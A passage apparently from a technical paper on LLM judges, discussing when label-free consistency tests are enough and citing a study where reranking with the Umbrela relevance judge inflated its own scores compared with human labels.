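An evaluator can reasonably reject candidates using the label-free tests alone, because a judge that reverses most of its verdicts after a swap is unreliable whatever the right verdicts are. The tests can also be enough for choosing a judge when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, such as when a developer compares early versions of a chatbot and will test the final one with users. The case for relying on the tests is stronger if the task resembles those on which they have predicted accuracy, and if the systems being compared differ widely in quality.

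The tests don't measure accuracy, so they are not enough when the evaluator has to state how accurate the judge is. They are also not enough when a wrong verdict could harm someone or the task calls for specialist judgment. *TASTE* covers only one specialist task, but its results show that a model that is strong on other tasks still needs to be checked.

Human labels are particularly important if developers use the judge to improve the system it assesses. Dietz and colleagues studied this with Umbrela, an LLM judge that rates how relevant documents are to a query. They used its ratings to reorder the results of search systems from a 2024 competition, which improved the results according to human assessors. But when Umbrela assessed the reordered results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Umbrela and the human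 assessors disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering. Screening Umbrela again would not have revealed the problem, because the judge itself had not changed.
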